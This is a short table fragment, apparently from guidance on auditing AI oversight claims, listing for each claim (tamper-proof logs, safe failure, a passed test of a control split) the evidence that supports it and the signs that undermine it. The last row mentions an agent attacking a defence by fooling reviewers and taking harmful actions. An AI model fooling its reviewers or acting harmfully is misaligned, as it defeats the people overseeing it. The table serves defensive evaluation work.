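| The log is complete and unaltered | A comparison with another party's records, and hashes deposited outside the company | The operator can rewrite both the log and its hashes |
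| The system fails safely | Records of drills in which staff disconnected each node | Nobody has tried it, or the machine restarts by itself |
| The split has passed a test | Predictions dated before the test, a run without the defence, and separate counts of fooled reviewers and harmful actions | The report gives a single success rate, or every attack started with the agent |
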